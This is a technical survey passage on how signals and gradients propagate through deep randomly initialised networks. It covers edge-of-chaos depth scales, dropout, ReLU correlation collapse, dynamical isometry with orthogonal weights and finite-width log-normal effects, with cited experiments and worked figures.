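In the ordered phase, c* = 1 and λ = χ₁. If χ₁ = 0.95, then ξ = −1/ln 0.95 ≈ 19.5 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks could be trained up to a depth of about 6ξ, or 117 layers in this case. For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, χ₁ = 0.95 corresponds to σ_w² ≈ 1.55. Lowering σ_w² to 1.5 reduces χ₁ to about 0.94 and the predicted limit to about 95 layers, while raising χ₁ to 0.99 would increase the limit to almost 600 layers. At the edge of chaos, λ = 1 and ξ is infinite.

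For tanh, the depth scale for lengths is much shorter than the one for correlations. At the edge of chaos with σ_b² = 0.05, each layer roughly halves any deviation of the variance from q*, even though the depth scale for correlations is infinite. We can therefore learn little from lengths about how many layers differences between inputs will survive.

One can measure ξ in an actual network by passing two different inputs through it, recording the correlation of their pre-activations at each layer, and plotting the logarithm of |c − c*| against depth. After the first few layers, the points should lie close to a straight line with slope −1/ξ.

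### The training test

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the prediction on tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers, σ_b² = 0.05 and values of σ_w² from 1 to 4, which cover both phases. They trained the networks with SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also with RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight, on MNIST. A grid search from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² in factors of ten gave learning rates of 10⁻³ for SGD up to about 200 layers, 10⁻⁴ for deeper networks, and 10⁻⁵ for RMSProp.

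*Deep Information Propagation* plots training accuracy against depth and weight variance and overlays the curves ξ, 2ξ and so on up to 6ξ, but sets no numerical threshold for success. Networks trained successfully up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, in a region that narrows towards the edge of chaos as depth increases. This relationship did not obviously depend on the dataset, the optimiser or the length of training, so stopping too early does not alone explain the failures beyond 6ξ.

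The shape of the region is good evidence for the theory, since ξ is calculated from the weight and bias variances alone. The factor of 6 is not derived from these variances. It means that training can tolerate the correlation signal shrinking by a factor of about e⁶ ≈ 400, and Schoenholz and colleagues say they do not know why. In the ordered phase the signal is proportional to the squared distance between two responses, so the distance shrinks only by a factor of about 20, and computer arithmetic can still resolve it easily. A different training procedure could well have a different limit. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* also notes that being close to the edge of chaos does not guarantee trainability.

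In the ordered phase, gradients vanish at the same rate as the differences between inputs, so either could explain a failure to train. In the chaotic phase, gradients explode, and the reported learning rates depend on depth but not on weight variance, so some networks may have failed because their steps were too large.

### Dropout as a test of gradient size against correlation

Dropout makes it possible to separate these explanations. It reduces overfitting by switching off random neurons at each training step. Each neuron stays on with probability ρ, and the network divides the remaining outputs by ρ to keep their mean the same.

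For a single input, dropout has the same effect on the variance as raising the weight variance from σ_w² to σ_w²/ρ. Smaller weights can compensate for this, so the size of the gradient can still be stable at any depth. When there are two inputs, dropout selects neurons independently for each, which raises both variances but doesn't change the covariance. Even two copies of the same image therefore become less correlated. In a network without biases whose variance has settled, one layer reduces their correlation from 1 to ρ. At every weight variance, the correlation converges with depth to some c* below 1, and ξ is finite.

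Schoenholz and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with dropout, at ρ = 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94. Switching off just 1 per cent of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted the trainable region well at all three rates. If only the size of the gradient mattered, these networks should still have trained at great depth near the edge of chaos calculated without dropout. The result is stronger evidence than the main experiment that correlations matter, since the gradients had a usable size in networks that failed. Dropout also makes every gradient noisier, but that is hard to treat as a rival explanation, because the theory predicts uncorrelated gradients from similar inputs.

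Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, calculated where the correlation settles and how quickly. Let h be the amount by which one layer of dropout lowers the correlation between two identical inputs. On what was the edge of chaos, a smooth activation function such as tanh moves a correlation of 1 − m closer to 1 by about ½km², where k is the second derivative of the correlation map at 1. The two effects balance when h = ½km². The slope of the map at that point is about 1 − km, so

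ξ ≈ 1/√(2kh).

For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, k is about 0.32, and 1 per cent dropout gives h ≈ 0.009. The formula then gives ξ ≈ 13, so the 6ξ rule puts the limit at about 80 layers, fairly close to the 100 or so that Schoenholz and colleagues observed.

ReLU follows a different law because its slope jumps at zero. Two nearly equal pre-activations can fall on opposite sides of zero, so that one passes through and the other becomes zero, and ξ therefore grows only as h^(−1/3). Reducing dropout by a factor of 100 lengthens ξ tenfold for tanh but less than fivefold for ReLU. With 1 per cent dropout and no biases, two copies of the same input in a ReLU network end up with a correlation of about 0.90, and ξ is only about 6 layers.

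The theory also implies that, for smooth activations at the edge, spreading a fixed total amount of dropout evenly over the layers makes the depth scale ξ as short as possible. This is because 1/ξ for the whole network is proportional to the average of √h over the layers, which is largest when the dropout is even. Putting twice the dropout in half of the layers and none in the rest lengthens ξ by a factor of about 1.4.

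This calculation does not determine which half. Fernandez Sarmiento argues separately that dropout near the input affects more of the network, and tested this by varying the position of a block of three dropout layers in a six-layer ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on new images fell from 43.1 per cent with the block at the input to 39.5 per cent with it at the output. This supports the argument about position but does not test the theory of correlations, because that theory gives the same depth scale wherever the block is placed.

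Fernandez Sarmiento also measured correlations in 12-layer ReLU networks before and after training. Before training, the correlations followed the recursion. With dropout of 0.1 per cent, the mean correlation between different CIFAR-10 images was 0.90 at the last layer, approaching a predicted limit of 0.98 with depth. After 35 epochs it had fallen to 0.76, so training can make different inputs easier to distinguish than they were at initialisation, at least in a network this shallow.

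### ReLU networks

The theory of phases applies only when the variance settles at the same value for every input. A ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases keeps the variance of its input, and adding random biases makes the variance grow without limit. The edge of chaos therefore shrinks from a curve to the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0, which is He initialisation.

In a ReLU layer without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the length of the output but not its direction. The correlation map is therefore the same for every weight variance, and χ₁ = σ_w²/2 measures only how lengths grow or decay. This is a reason not to apply the 6ξ rule to ReLU networks. Xavier initialisation has σ_w² = 1 in equal-width layers, so χ₁ = 0.5, and the formula would give ξ ≈ 1.4 and a limit of about 9 layers. But Kaiming He's 22-layer network trained with Xavier initialisation.

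Hayou and colleagues derive the ReLU map from its slope. At correlation c, the slope is twice the probability that a neuron is active for both inputs, or ½ + arcsin(c)/π. Integrating this, with the condition that 1 maps to 1, gives

c_next = (1/π) × [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)].

Two inputs at right angles have correlation c = 0. Their correlation rises to 1/π ≈ 0.318 after the first layer, 0.494 after the second and 0.605 after the third. Each layer increases any correlation below 1 (c_next > c), so the correlation keeps rising towards 1.

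The rate of approach follows from the shape of the map near 1. Write γ = 1 − c. For small γ, expanding the formula gives

γ_next ≈ γ − sγ^(3/2), with s = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.30.

The linear term does not shrink γ at all, so the decay is slower than exponential. Taking the inverse square root of both sides turns the recursion into simple counting: 1/√γ grows by about s/2 ≈ 0.15 per layer. After l layers 1/√γ ≈ 0.15l, so

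1 − c ≈ 4/(s²l²) = 9π²/(2l²) ≈ 44/l².

| Layers | Correlation, starting from 0 | Correlation, starting from 0.9 | 1 − c, starting from 0 | 44/l² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.956 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.975 | 0.052 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.9964 | 0.9971 | 0.0036 | 0.0044 |

The formula is inaccurate for shallow networks, and its value is about 20 per cent too high at 100 layers. At that depth, the correlation between two unrelated inputs differs by less than 0.001 from the correlation between two very similar ones.

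Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, describe the same collapse for a single neuron. He initialisation preserves the variance of a pre-activation over random inputs and random weights together. This total is the sum of the variance over inputs in one fixed network and the squared mean over inputs, which differs from neuron to neuron. For random inputs in a wide network, the share due to the inputs equals the 1 − c in the table for inputs that start at right angles, and it falls to about 1 per cent by layer 50. Most neurons then have a large positive or negative mean with small fluctuations around it, so they are active for nearly all inputs or almost none, and the upper layers are almost linear.

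Luther and Seung checked this in 50-layer networks with widths from 30 to 3,000. The collapse occurred at every width but was milder in narrow networks. It also appeared in two convolutional networks given real images. One of these has skip connections from early to late layers, and in that network the collapse partly reversed after about the twelfth layer.

Batch normalisation removes the collapse by subtracting from each pre-activation its mean over a batch of inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. But this makes the gradient grow in the backward pass. One ReLU layer reduces the variance over inputs to 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68 of the total, and scaling it back up multiplies the squared gradient by 1/0.68 ≈ 1.47. In networks of 50 layers and width 3,000, the logarithm of the squared gradient grew by 0.381 per layer, compared with a predicted 0.383. Over 50 layers, the squared gradient grows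 by a factor of about 200 million.

To see whether the collapse affects training, Luther and Seung compared two ways of initialising their convolutional networks. One scaled the weights to keep the total variance constant. The other also set each bias to cancel the neuron's mean over a sample of inputs, which preserves the variance over inputs. The second method trained faster on both tasks, with SGD and with Adam, another adaptive optimiser. The ratio of mean to fluctuation became similar in the two sets of networks after a few thousand steps, but the networks that started with centred neurons still had a lower loss after 10,000. Preserving the variance over inputs does make gradients grow towards the input. That growth was evidently tolerable at the depths of these networks, around 10 and 23 convolutional layers, but it might not be at 50.

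### Compression at the edge of chaos

An infinite depth scale does not mean that correlations stay put. It means only that they no longer approach 1 exponentially. For smooth activations on the edge, Hayou and colleagues show that

1 − c ≈ β/l, where β = 2E[φ′(√q* g)²]/(q* × E[φ″(√q* g)²]).

For tanh with σ_b² = 0.05, β is about 6.3. After 100 layers, 1 − c is about 0.06, compared with 0.0036 for ReLU, so tanh also makes inputs more similar with depth, but much more slowly.

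Hayou and colleagues compared activations by training networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST with SGD and measuring their accuracy on new images. In the ordered phase, with σ_w = σ_b = 1, every network stayed at chance level, about 10 per cent. On the edge, ReLU reached 67 per cent after ten epochs, tanh 90 per cent and ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, 96 per cent. After 100 epochs, they reached 94, 97 and 98 per cent respectively. One would expect this order from the rates of compression, though the activations also differ in other ways that affect training.

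Moving along the edge towards smaller biases increases β. Hayou and colleagues suggest choosing σ_b so that β roughly equals the depth L. For tanh on MNIST, this rule gives σ_b = 0.071 at 30 layers and 0.022 at 200. A search in steps of 0.02 found the best accuracy at 0.08 and 0.02 respectively. The agreement at 200 layers is weaker evidence, because the search included no values below 0.02.

At the endpoint of the edge of chaos, where the biases are zero and σ_w = 1/φ′(0), the correlation between two inputs converges to a value below 1. Combette and colleagues show that for activations with φ″(0) = 0, such as tanh and sine, this limit still depends on the initial correlation. They identify this as the only practical setting with that property. However, the variance no longer settles at a positive value. For tanh it falls as about 1/(2l) at layer l, so after 100 layers a typical pre-activation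 is only about 0.07, where tanh is nearly linear. The deeper layers therefore largely preserve the angles between inputs, even as the lengths slowly shrink. This shows that strict norm preservation is not necessary for keeping inputs distinguishable, and it is not sufficient either.

### Reshaping the activation function

One can change the activation function, instead of searching for a better weight variance, until the correlation map has the desired shape. In a simple case, Price and colleagues cap their sparse activations, which brings the slope of the variance map at q* below 1 while χ₁ stays at 1.

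Deep Kernel Shaping, the method of *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), applies the idea to the network as a whole. Applying the correlation map once for each layer gives a global map from the correlation of two inputs to the correlation of the two outputs. In a very deep network on the edge of chaos, this global map is nearly constant. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, describe how the method prevents this. It replaces φ(x) by γ(φ(αx + β) + δ) and chooses the four constants to meet four conditions:

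- a variance of 1 stays at 1 from layer to layer;
- the variance map has slope 1 there;
- the global correlation map sends 0 to 0;
- the global correlation map has a modest slope at 1, such as 1.5.

The last two conditions are enough to control the whole correlation map, which is a power series in c with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. If the map sends 0 to 0 and has slope 1.5 at c = 1, the coefficient of the linear term must be at least 0.5, so the map cannot be close to a constant. Over 50 layers, a global slope of 1.5 means χ₁ ≈ 1.008 per layer, slightly on the chaotic side of the edge. A global slope of exactly 1 would force every layer to be linear.

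The method does not fully work for ReLU. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number only scales its output, so one of the four constants is redundant. Zhang and colleagues use a leaky ReLU instead and treat its slope a for negative inputs as the adjustable constant. With the weight variance that preserves lengths, the map for one layer is

c_next = c + (1 − a)²/(π(1 + a²)) × [√(1 − c²) − c arccos c].

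Setting a = 0 recovers the ReLU map, and a = 1 gives a linear layer that leaves c unchanged. One sets a target for the output correlation of two inputs at right angles and solves for a. A target of 0.5 gives a ≈ 0.72 with 50 layers and 0.79 with 100, whereas ordinary ReLU would give a correlation of 0.99 or above. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed target, the global map approaches a well-behaved curve as depth increases instead of collapsing to a constant.

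The drawback is that each layer becomes more nearly linear as the network gets deeper. A target of 0 would preserve right angles perfectly, but it would require a = 1, which would make the network linear. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept some compression. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network built this way nearly matched the accuracy of a comparable network with skip connections.

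## Controlling every direction of the Jacobian with orthogonal weights

The checks so far follow one input, or a pair of inputs, through the network. A layer with N neurons can vary in N independent directions, and the growth factor χ₁ describes only the average growth across them. One layer's Jacobian is DW, where W is the weight matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes φ′. Its mean squared singular value is χ₁. For L layers, the Jacobian is a product of L such matrices, and its mean squared singular value is χ₁^L. Setting χ₁ = 1 therefore keeps the mean at 1 for every depth, but individual singular values can still differ from 1.

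### A product of Gaussian matrices

In a linear network D is the identity, so the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) gives the distribution of the Jacobian's singular values at infinite width, for Gaussian weights with σ_w² = 1. The largest squared singular value is (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L, or roughly eL in a deep network, where e ≈ 2.72. The other columns below follow from the same distribution.

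| Layers | Mean squared singular value | Largest singular value | Median singular value | Directions stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 39 per cent |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 0.03 | 15 per cent |
| 100 | 1 | 16.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 per cent |

After 100 layers, a few large values keep the mean at 1, while half of all directions have shrunk by a factor of 10¹⁵ or more. This network still passes both earlier checks. A typical input has a component along every direction, so the stretching and shrinking average out and its squared length stays the same. At infinite width, the correlation between two given inputs also stays the same. But an error vector that lies along one of the shrunken directions shrinks to almost nothing on its way back through the network.

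### Dynamical isometry

Dynamical isometry is the condition that all singular values of the input-output Jacobian are close to 1. The network then roughly preserves the length of every signal and error vector, and the angles between them.

Orthogonal weights achieve this exactly in a linear network. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which makes it a rotation or a reflection: ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖² for every x. Products of orthogonal matrices are orthogonal, because

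(W₂W₁)ᵀ(W₂W₁) = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁ = I.

All singular values therefore equal 1 at any depth and width. To generate a random orthogonal matrix, one draws a Gaussian matrix, splits it into an orthogonal and a triangular factor (the QR decomposition), and keeps the orthogonal factor.

Orthogonal weights do not keep all the singular values near 1 in a ReLU network. About half of a ReLU layer's neurons output zero for a given input, so about half of the diagonal entries of D are zero, and at least as large a share of the Jacobian's singular values are zero. The rest must have a mean square of at least about 2 to keep the overall mean square at 1. Adding layers increases the imbalance because each layer zeroes a different half. Pennington and colleagues show that with random orthogonal weights and σ_w² = 2, the largest squared singular value in a network of L layers is L^L/(L − 1)^(L−1). For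 100 layers, the largest singular value is 16.4, almost the same as in the Gaussian linear network.

A tanh network can come close to isometry, because tanh has a slope of nearly 1 for small inputs. Pennington and colleagues work this out for hard tanh, which is exactly linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside. Let p be the fraction of neurons in the linear range. With χ₁ = 1, the largest squared singular value in a deep network is about

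- eL/p for Gaussian weights;
- eL(1 − p)/p for orthogonal weights.

Making the pre-activations smaller brings p closer to 1, but this removes the growth with depth only if the weights are orthogonal. A network of L layers needs p of about 1 − 1/L. For 200 layers, 99.5 per cent of neurons must therefore be in the linear range, which requires pre-activations with a standard deviation of about 0.36. The largest singular value is then about 1.65 with orthogonal weights, compared with 23 with Gaussian weights. This initialisation lies on the edge of chaos near its endpoint, where the biases are zero and σ_w² = 1. The drawback, as with Zhang and colleagues' adjusted ReLU, is that the network starts out almost linear.

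The result for ReLU applies to orthogonal matrices drawn at random, but not to a special construction by Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018). In *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, they build each weight matrix from four blocks, with W₀ and −W₀ in the top row and −W₀ and W₀ in the bottom row. Each neuron with pre-activation h then has a partner with pre-activation −h, and since ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) = h, the next layer can recover h. The network is initially equivalent to a linear network of half its width, and an orthogonal W₀ makes it an exact isometry. The blocks can change independently during training, so the network can still learn nonlinear functions.

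Burkholz and Dubatovka trained ReLU networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps. Both an orthogonal and a Gaussian W₀ gave higher test accuracy than He initialisation, especially in the deeper networks, and the orthogonal version was the most reliable. A product of Gaussian matrices is not an isometry, so the success of the Gaussian version suggests that much of the gain came from keeping inputs distinguishable. Ten layers are too few to show much of the difference between the orthogonal and Gaussian versions.

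### Training with orthogonal and Gaussian weights

Interest in isometry started with linear networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the learning dynamics of deep linear networks in 2013 and found that with orthogonal weights, unlike Gaussian ones, the number of epochs needed does not depend on depth. But replacing Gaussian with orthogonal weights in nonlinear networks had given mixed results, and Pennington and colleagues wanted to explain why.

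They trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10, all with χ₁ = 1, and chose the best learning rate for each by grid search. One group used tanh with σ_w² = 1.05, which keeps typical pre-activations at about 0.16, where tanh is nearly linear. The second used tanh with σ_w² = 2, and the third used ReLU. As the theory predicts, orthogonal weights helped a lot in the nearly linear tanh networks and very little in the other two groups. The nearly linear tanh networks with orthogonal weights learned orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks, and the ranking was the same with four optimisers. This largely explains the earlier mixed results.

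The comparison with ReLU is confounded because 200 ReLU layers also make all inputs nearly indistinguishable. Comparing orthogonal with Gaussian weights in the same tanh network is cleaner, since the infinite-width correlation map is the same for both. But these networks are only twice as wide as they are deep. At that ratio, Gaussian weights also cause large random deviations from the infinite-width prediction, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the spread in singular values.

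Orthogonal tanh networks learned fastest and reached the best test accuracy when their pre-activations started small but not vanishingly small, so more isometry at the start was not always better. The Jacobian stayed close to an isometry for some time during training, and it did so for longest at this same setting. The number of SGD steps needed to reach about 25 per cent accuracy grew as the square root of depth, so these networks did not quite match linear ones.

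Xiao, Bahri and colleagues extended the method to convolutional networks in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018). A convolution is a linear operation, so it can be written as a weight matrix, but that matrix has a repeating structure that an ordinary random orthogonal matrix lacks. They used a construction from wavelet theory to draw random kernels (the small arrays of weights applied to each patch) that preserve the length of every input.

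They then trained a tanh network with 4,000 convolutional layers on MNIST, without skip connections or normalisation, and with the same weight variance for both kinds of weights:

| Weights | Result |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Training and test accuracy below 60 per cent after 90,000 steps (about 60 epochs) |
| Orthogonal | Test accuracy above 60 per cent after 1 epoch and 95 per cent after 10,000 steps (about 7 epochs) |

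The networks behaved very differently even though they had the same χ₁. With 128 channels per layer, the network was about 30 times as deep as it was wide, and random deviations probably contributed a good deal to the failure of the Gaussian version.

On CIFAR-10, networks with orthogonal kernels reached 100 per cent training accuracy at depths of thousands of layers, but test accuracy fell with depth, to about 70 per cent at 2,048 layers. At 8,192 layers the network did only slightly better on new images than a fully connected one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to how the weight variance is spread across the kernel. If the variance is the same at all nine positions of a 3 × 3 kernel, each layer mixes information from neighbouring pixels, and after many layers only the spatially uniform part of the signal is left.

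Their remedy, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, puts an orthogonal matrix at the centre of each kernel and zeros everywhere else, so at the start each position passes on its own signal without mixing it with those of other positions. With this initialisation, networks of 10,000 layers reached 99 per cent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the number of epochs needed for training did not depend on depth. However, test performance levelled off somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers.

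### How wide a deep linear network has to be

These experiments show that orthogonal weights helped in particular networks. For linear networks there are also proofs, which cover all of training, not just the start. They concern gradient descent on the squared loss of a network with L weight matrices, and how the width N must grow with L for training to be fast.

Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, prove that with orthogonal weights the required width does not depend on depth at all. It depends on the number of outputs, the size of the target function and the data. What matters about the data is mainly κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX, where the columns of X are the training inputs. A large κ means that the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. With the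 largest learning rate that the theorem allows, which is proportional to 1/L, each step multiplies the excess loss by at most

1 − 1/(4κ).

This rate does not depend on depth. With κ = 10, the bound on the excess loss halves about every 27 steps, whether the network has 10 layers or 10,000. Gradient descent on an ordinary linear regression converges at the same rate, up to a constant.

For Gaussian weights, Du and Hu proved in 2019 that training is fast if the width is at least of order L × rκ³d, up to logarithmic factors, where r is the number of linearly independent inputs and d is the number of outputs. Hu and colleagues show that this dependence on L is nearly the best possible. If all widths are at most of order L^(1−γ) for some γ between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the squared size of the targets for a number of steps exponential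 in L^γ. This is about the loss of a network that outputs zero. A larger learning rate does not help unless it is exponentially large.

The proof for orthogonal weights tracks the network's outputs U on the training set instead of its weights. One step of gradient descent changes U by

−ηP(U − Y) + terms of order η²,

where Y contains the targets and P is the tangent kernel on the training set. P is a sum with one term per layer. Each term combines the product of all the weight matrices below that layer, applied to the data, with the product of all those above it. At the start these products are isometries up to a known scale, so every layer contributes equally and the eigenvalues of P are L/d times those of XᵀX. The error therefore shrinks in every direction.

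The proof must still show that the products stay close to isometries as the weights change. Depth could prevent this, because small changes in L matrices multiply. Hu and colleagues argue by induction. As long as the products are within 10 per cent of an isometry, the loss falls geometrically, which limits the total distance each matrix moves. Since all L layers help reduce the error, each has to move only about 1/L as far as a single layer would. The combined effect of the L changes then does not grow with depth, and a large enough fixed width keeps it below 10 per cent. The products are therefore still near-isometries at the next step, and the argument repeats.

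The negative result for Gaussian weights holds because a vector's expected length can shrink even when its expected squared length stays the same. Each layer multiplies the squared length by an independent random factor with mean 1. The square root of this factor has a mean of at most 1 − 0.1/N, so a vector of length 1 has an expected length of at most (1 − 0.1/N)^L after L layers. With N = 10 and L = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, although the expected squared length is still exactly 1. Any long stretch of layers shrinks its input similarly. The gradient for a given weight matrix contains the product of all the other matrices, so it is also exponentially small, and the weights take exponentially many steps to leave the region where this holds.

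Hu and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data, using networks with depths from 1 to 700 and widths from 10 to 1,000. After 10,000 training steps, a sharp boundary separated networks with a small loss from networks that had barely learned. The width at this boundary grew in proportion to depth for Gaussian weights but was roughly the same at every depth for orthogonal weights. The input had 1,024 dimensions, and the theorem for orthogonal weights assumes hidden layers at least as wide as the input, so the pattern extends beyond what they proved.

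The theorems establish a benefit of orthogonal weights for networks that are deep compared with their width. A linear network with 100 layers and many thousands of neurons in each may train quickly with either Gaussian or orthogonal weights, depending on the data and on constants that the theorems leave open. Gaussian weights can suffice even though the singular values of the Gaussian product above spread out with depth at any width, because fast training does not require isometry in every direction, at least when the inputs and outputs span few directions compared with the width. In the formula for P, the matrices below a layer act only on the training inputs, and those above it matter only for the outputs. The proof therefore needs near-isometry only along these few directions, not all N, and a wide Gaussian network provides that.

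### Nonlinear networks at infinite depth

In a nonlinear network even orthogonal weights cannot maintain isometry indefinitely. Combette and colleagues study the endpoint of the edge of chaos for activations such as tanh and sine, and take the width to infinity before the depth. The pre-activation variance at layer l falls there as 1/(Al), with A = 2 for tanh and A = 1 for sine. For small pre-activations the mean squared slope is 1 − A times the variance, so layer l multiplies the mean squared singular value by about

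1 − A × 1/(Al) = 1 − 1/l.

The constant A cancels. The product of these factors between layers 10 and 100 is exactly 10/100, so the mean squared singular value falls by a factor of ten. In general it falls as 1/L. Orthogonal weights do not change this, because the decrease comes from the slopes of the activation function.

Pennington and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion because they fixed the depth and then chose pre-activations small enough for it, treating the pre-activation variance as the same in every layer. Combette and colleagues instead fix the setting and let the depth grow, so the two results are compatible. If the variance starts at a small value q₀, the same approximation gives a mean squared singular value of about 1/(1 + Aq₀L). For 100 layers of tanh, this is 0.33 with q₀ = 0.01 and 0.83 with q₀ = 0.001. Smaller inputs therefore allow deeper networks, but for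 any fixed positive q₀ the mean squared singular value still tends to zero as the depth grows.

Orthogonal weights still control how far the singular values spread around their shrinking mean. If the number of outputs grows in proportion to the width, the standard deviation of the squared singular values, divided by their mean, grows as √L with Gaussian weights but stays bounded with orthogonal ones. With orthogonal weights, all directions therefore shrink at a similar rate, which does much less harm than losing some and amplifying others. In sine networks with 256 layers of 256 neurons, the measured mean fell as 1/l, as predicted. The prediction failed for Gaussian weights once the depth reached the width, but continued to hold for orthogonal weights.

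The same difference appears in the correlations between inputs. In a layer of finite width, a Gaussian matrix slightly and randomly changes the inner product of two signals, and these changes add up to a relative error in the correlation of order √(L/N). An orthogonal matrix preserves inner products exactly. The only remaining errors come from the activation function and matter less as the pre-activations shrink, so the relative error stays at order 1/√N at any depth.

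Combette and colleagues also find that the decay of the Jacobian does not spoil the tangent kernel. The kernel is a sum over layers, and the contribution of layer l is the covariance of the two inputs' signals at that layer times the overlap of their Jacobians from there to the output. The covariance is about ρ/(Al), where ρ is the correlation that the two inputs approach at large depth. The Jacobian part shrinks by l/L between layer l and the output. Multiplying the two gives

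ρ/(Al) × l/L = ρ/(AL),

which is the same for every layer. The L layers together contribute ρ/A, so at large depth the tangent kernel is proportional to the correlation (when φ′(0) = 1, as for tanh and sine).

In untrained orthogonal networks with 128 layers of 256 neurons, the kernel entries followed the predicted lines, with a slope of 1 for sine and ½ for tanh. These measurements predict how training proceeds only where the kernel stays nearly constant. The theory does not cover ReLU because it assumes a bounded and differentiable activation.

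Where it applies, the similarity of the inputs determines how fast the network learns to separate them. For two inputs with a final correlation of 0.9, the kernel of a deep tanh network has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.45 off it. Its eigenvalues are 0.95 for the sum of the two outputs and 0.05 for their difference, so gradient descent learns the difference 19 times more slowly than the sum. If the inputs' initial correlation was also 0.9, orthogonal weights cannot improve this ratio of eigenvalues, since even a perfectly isometric linear network has the same one. The ratio is κ in Hu and colleagues' theorem.

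## Correcting the prediction for finite width

In a ReLU layer with 500 neurons, the squared length of the output typically differs from its infinite-width value by about 10 per cent, in either direction. Each layer multiplies the signal it receives, so these errors do not simply cancel over many layers. A single randomly initialised network therefore usually differs from the mean over all networks in a predictable direction.

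### Why most networks shrink while the mean stays constant

Suppose each layer multiplies the squared length of a signal by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The mean factor is 1, so the mean squared length over many networks does not change with depth. But a network with equal numbers of both factors shrinks the squared length by 4 per cent for every two layers, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 100 layers, 13 per cent of it is left. The mean is preserved only because a few networks have many more factors of 1.2 than of 0.8, and the squared length grows enormously in those networks.

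In a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, one layer multiplies the squared length by the average of N independent terms, each equal to 2 × ReLU(g)² for a standard Gaussian g. Such a term has mean 1 and mean square 6, so its variance is 5. The factor for the layer is therefore 1 + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 5/N. Taking logarithms turns the product over layers into a sum, and

ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ½ε².

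The first term averages to zero but the second does not. Each layer lowers the logarithm by 5/(2N) on average and adds a random part with variance 5/N. After L layers,

ln(‖h_L‖²/‖h₀‖²) ≈ −5L/(2N) + √(5L/N) × g.

The logarithm of the squared length follows a random walk with a downward drift, and the median squared length is e^(−5L/2N) times that of the input. The mean of a log-normal variable is e^(σ²/2) times its median, where σ² is the variance of its logarithm. Here that factor is e^(5L/2N), so the mean squared length exactly equals that of the input.

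With L = N = 100, the mean squared length is the same at the output as at the input, while the median falls to about 0.08 of it. About 87 per cent of such networks shrink their input. Half of the mean comes from the 1.3 per cent of networks that multiplied the squared length by 12 or more. Widening the layers to 1,000 neurons raises the median to about 0.78. Only the depth-to-width ratio matters in this approximation:

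| L/N | Median squared length | Range covering 90 per cent of networks | Networks that shrink the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.68 to 1.4 | 54 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.24 to 2.5 | 64 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.02 to 3.9 | 79 per cent |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.002 to 3.2 | 87 per cent |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.000001 to 0.3 | 97 per cent |

The mean is 1 in every row.

### How far the log-normal law reaches

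Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove this law for weights from any symmetric distribution with finite moments and no single value of positive probability. The widths N₁, N₂, … may differ from layer to layer. The logarithm of the squared length per neuron is then close to a Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

β = (3/p − 1) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + … + 1/N_L)

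and p is the probability that a neuron is active. ReLU has p = ½, which gives the factor 5, and a linear network has p = 1, which gives 2. If the weights are not Gaussian, β contains one more term, which comes from the first layer alone and is negligible in wide networks. The theorem also covers gradients, because the Jacobian of a random ReLU network has singular values with the same distribution as those of the matrix product in the proof.

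Infinite-width theory misses this effect because it takes the width to infinity before the depth, which leaves the logarithm at zero. If the width is fixed and the depth grows without limit, almost every signal vanishes. The log-normal law describes the intermediate case, where depth and width grow together.

The theorem's error bound is weak because, for a fixed L/N, it shrinks only as N^(−1/5), which is about 0.4 at width 100. The proof alone therefore does not establish that the law is accurate in networks of practical size, but simulations suggest that it is. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) fixes the width at 100 and raises the depth from 1 to 50. The output distribution moves away from a Gaussian but stays very close to the predicted distribution, that of a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal variable.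 *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) derives the same product and concludes that a Gaussian approximates the outputs of a deep, wide network well only if L/N is tiny.

All of this concerns a single input. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) notes that much less is known about ReLU networks with several inputs when depth and width grow together.

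### Two failure modes

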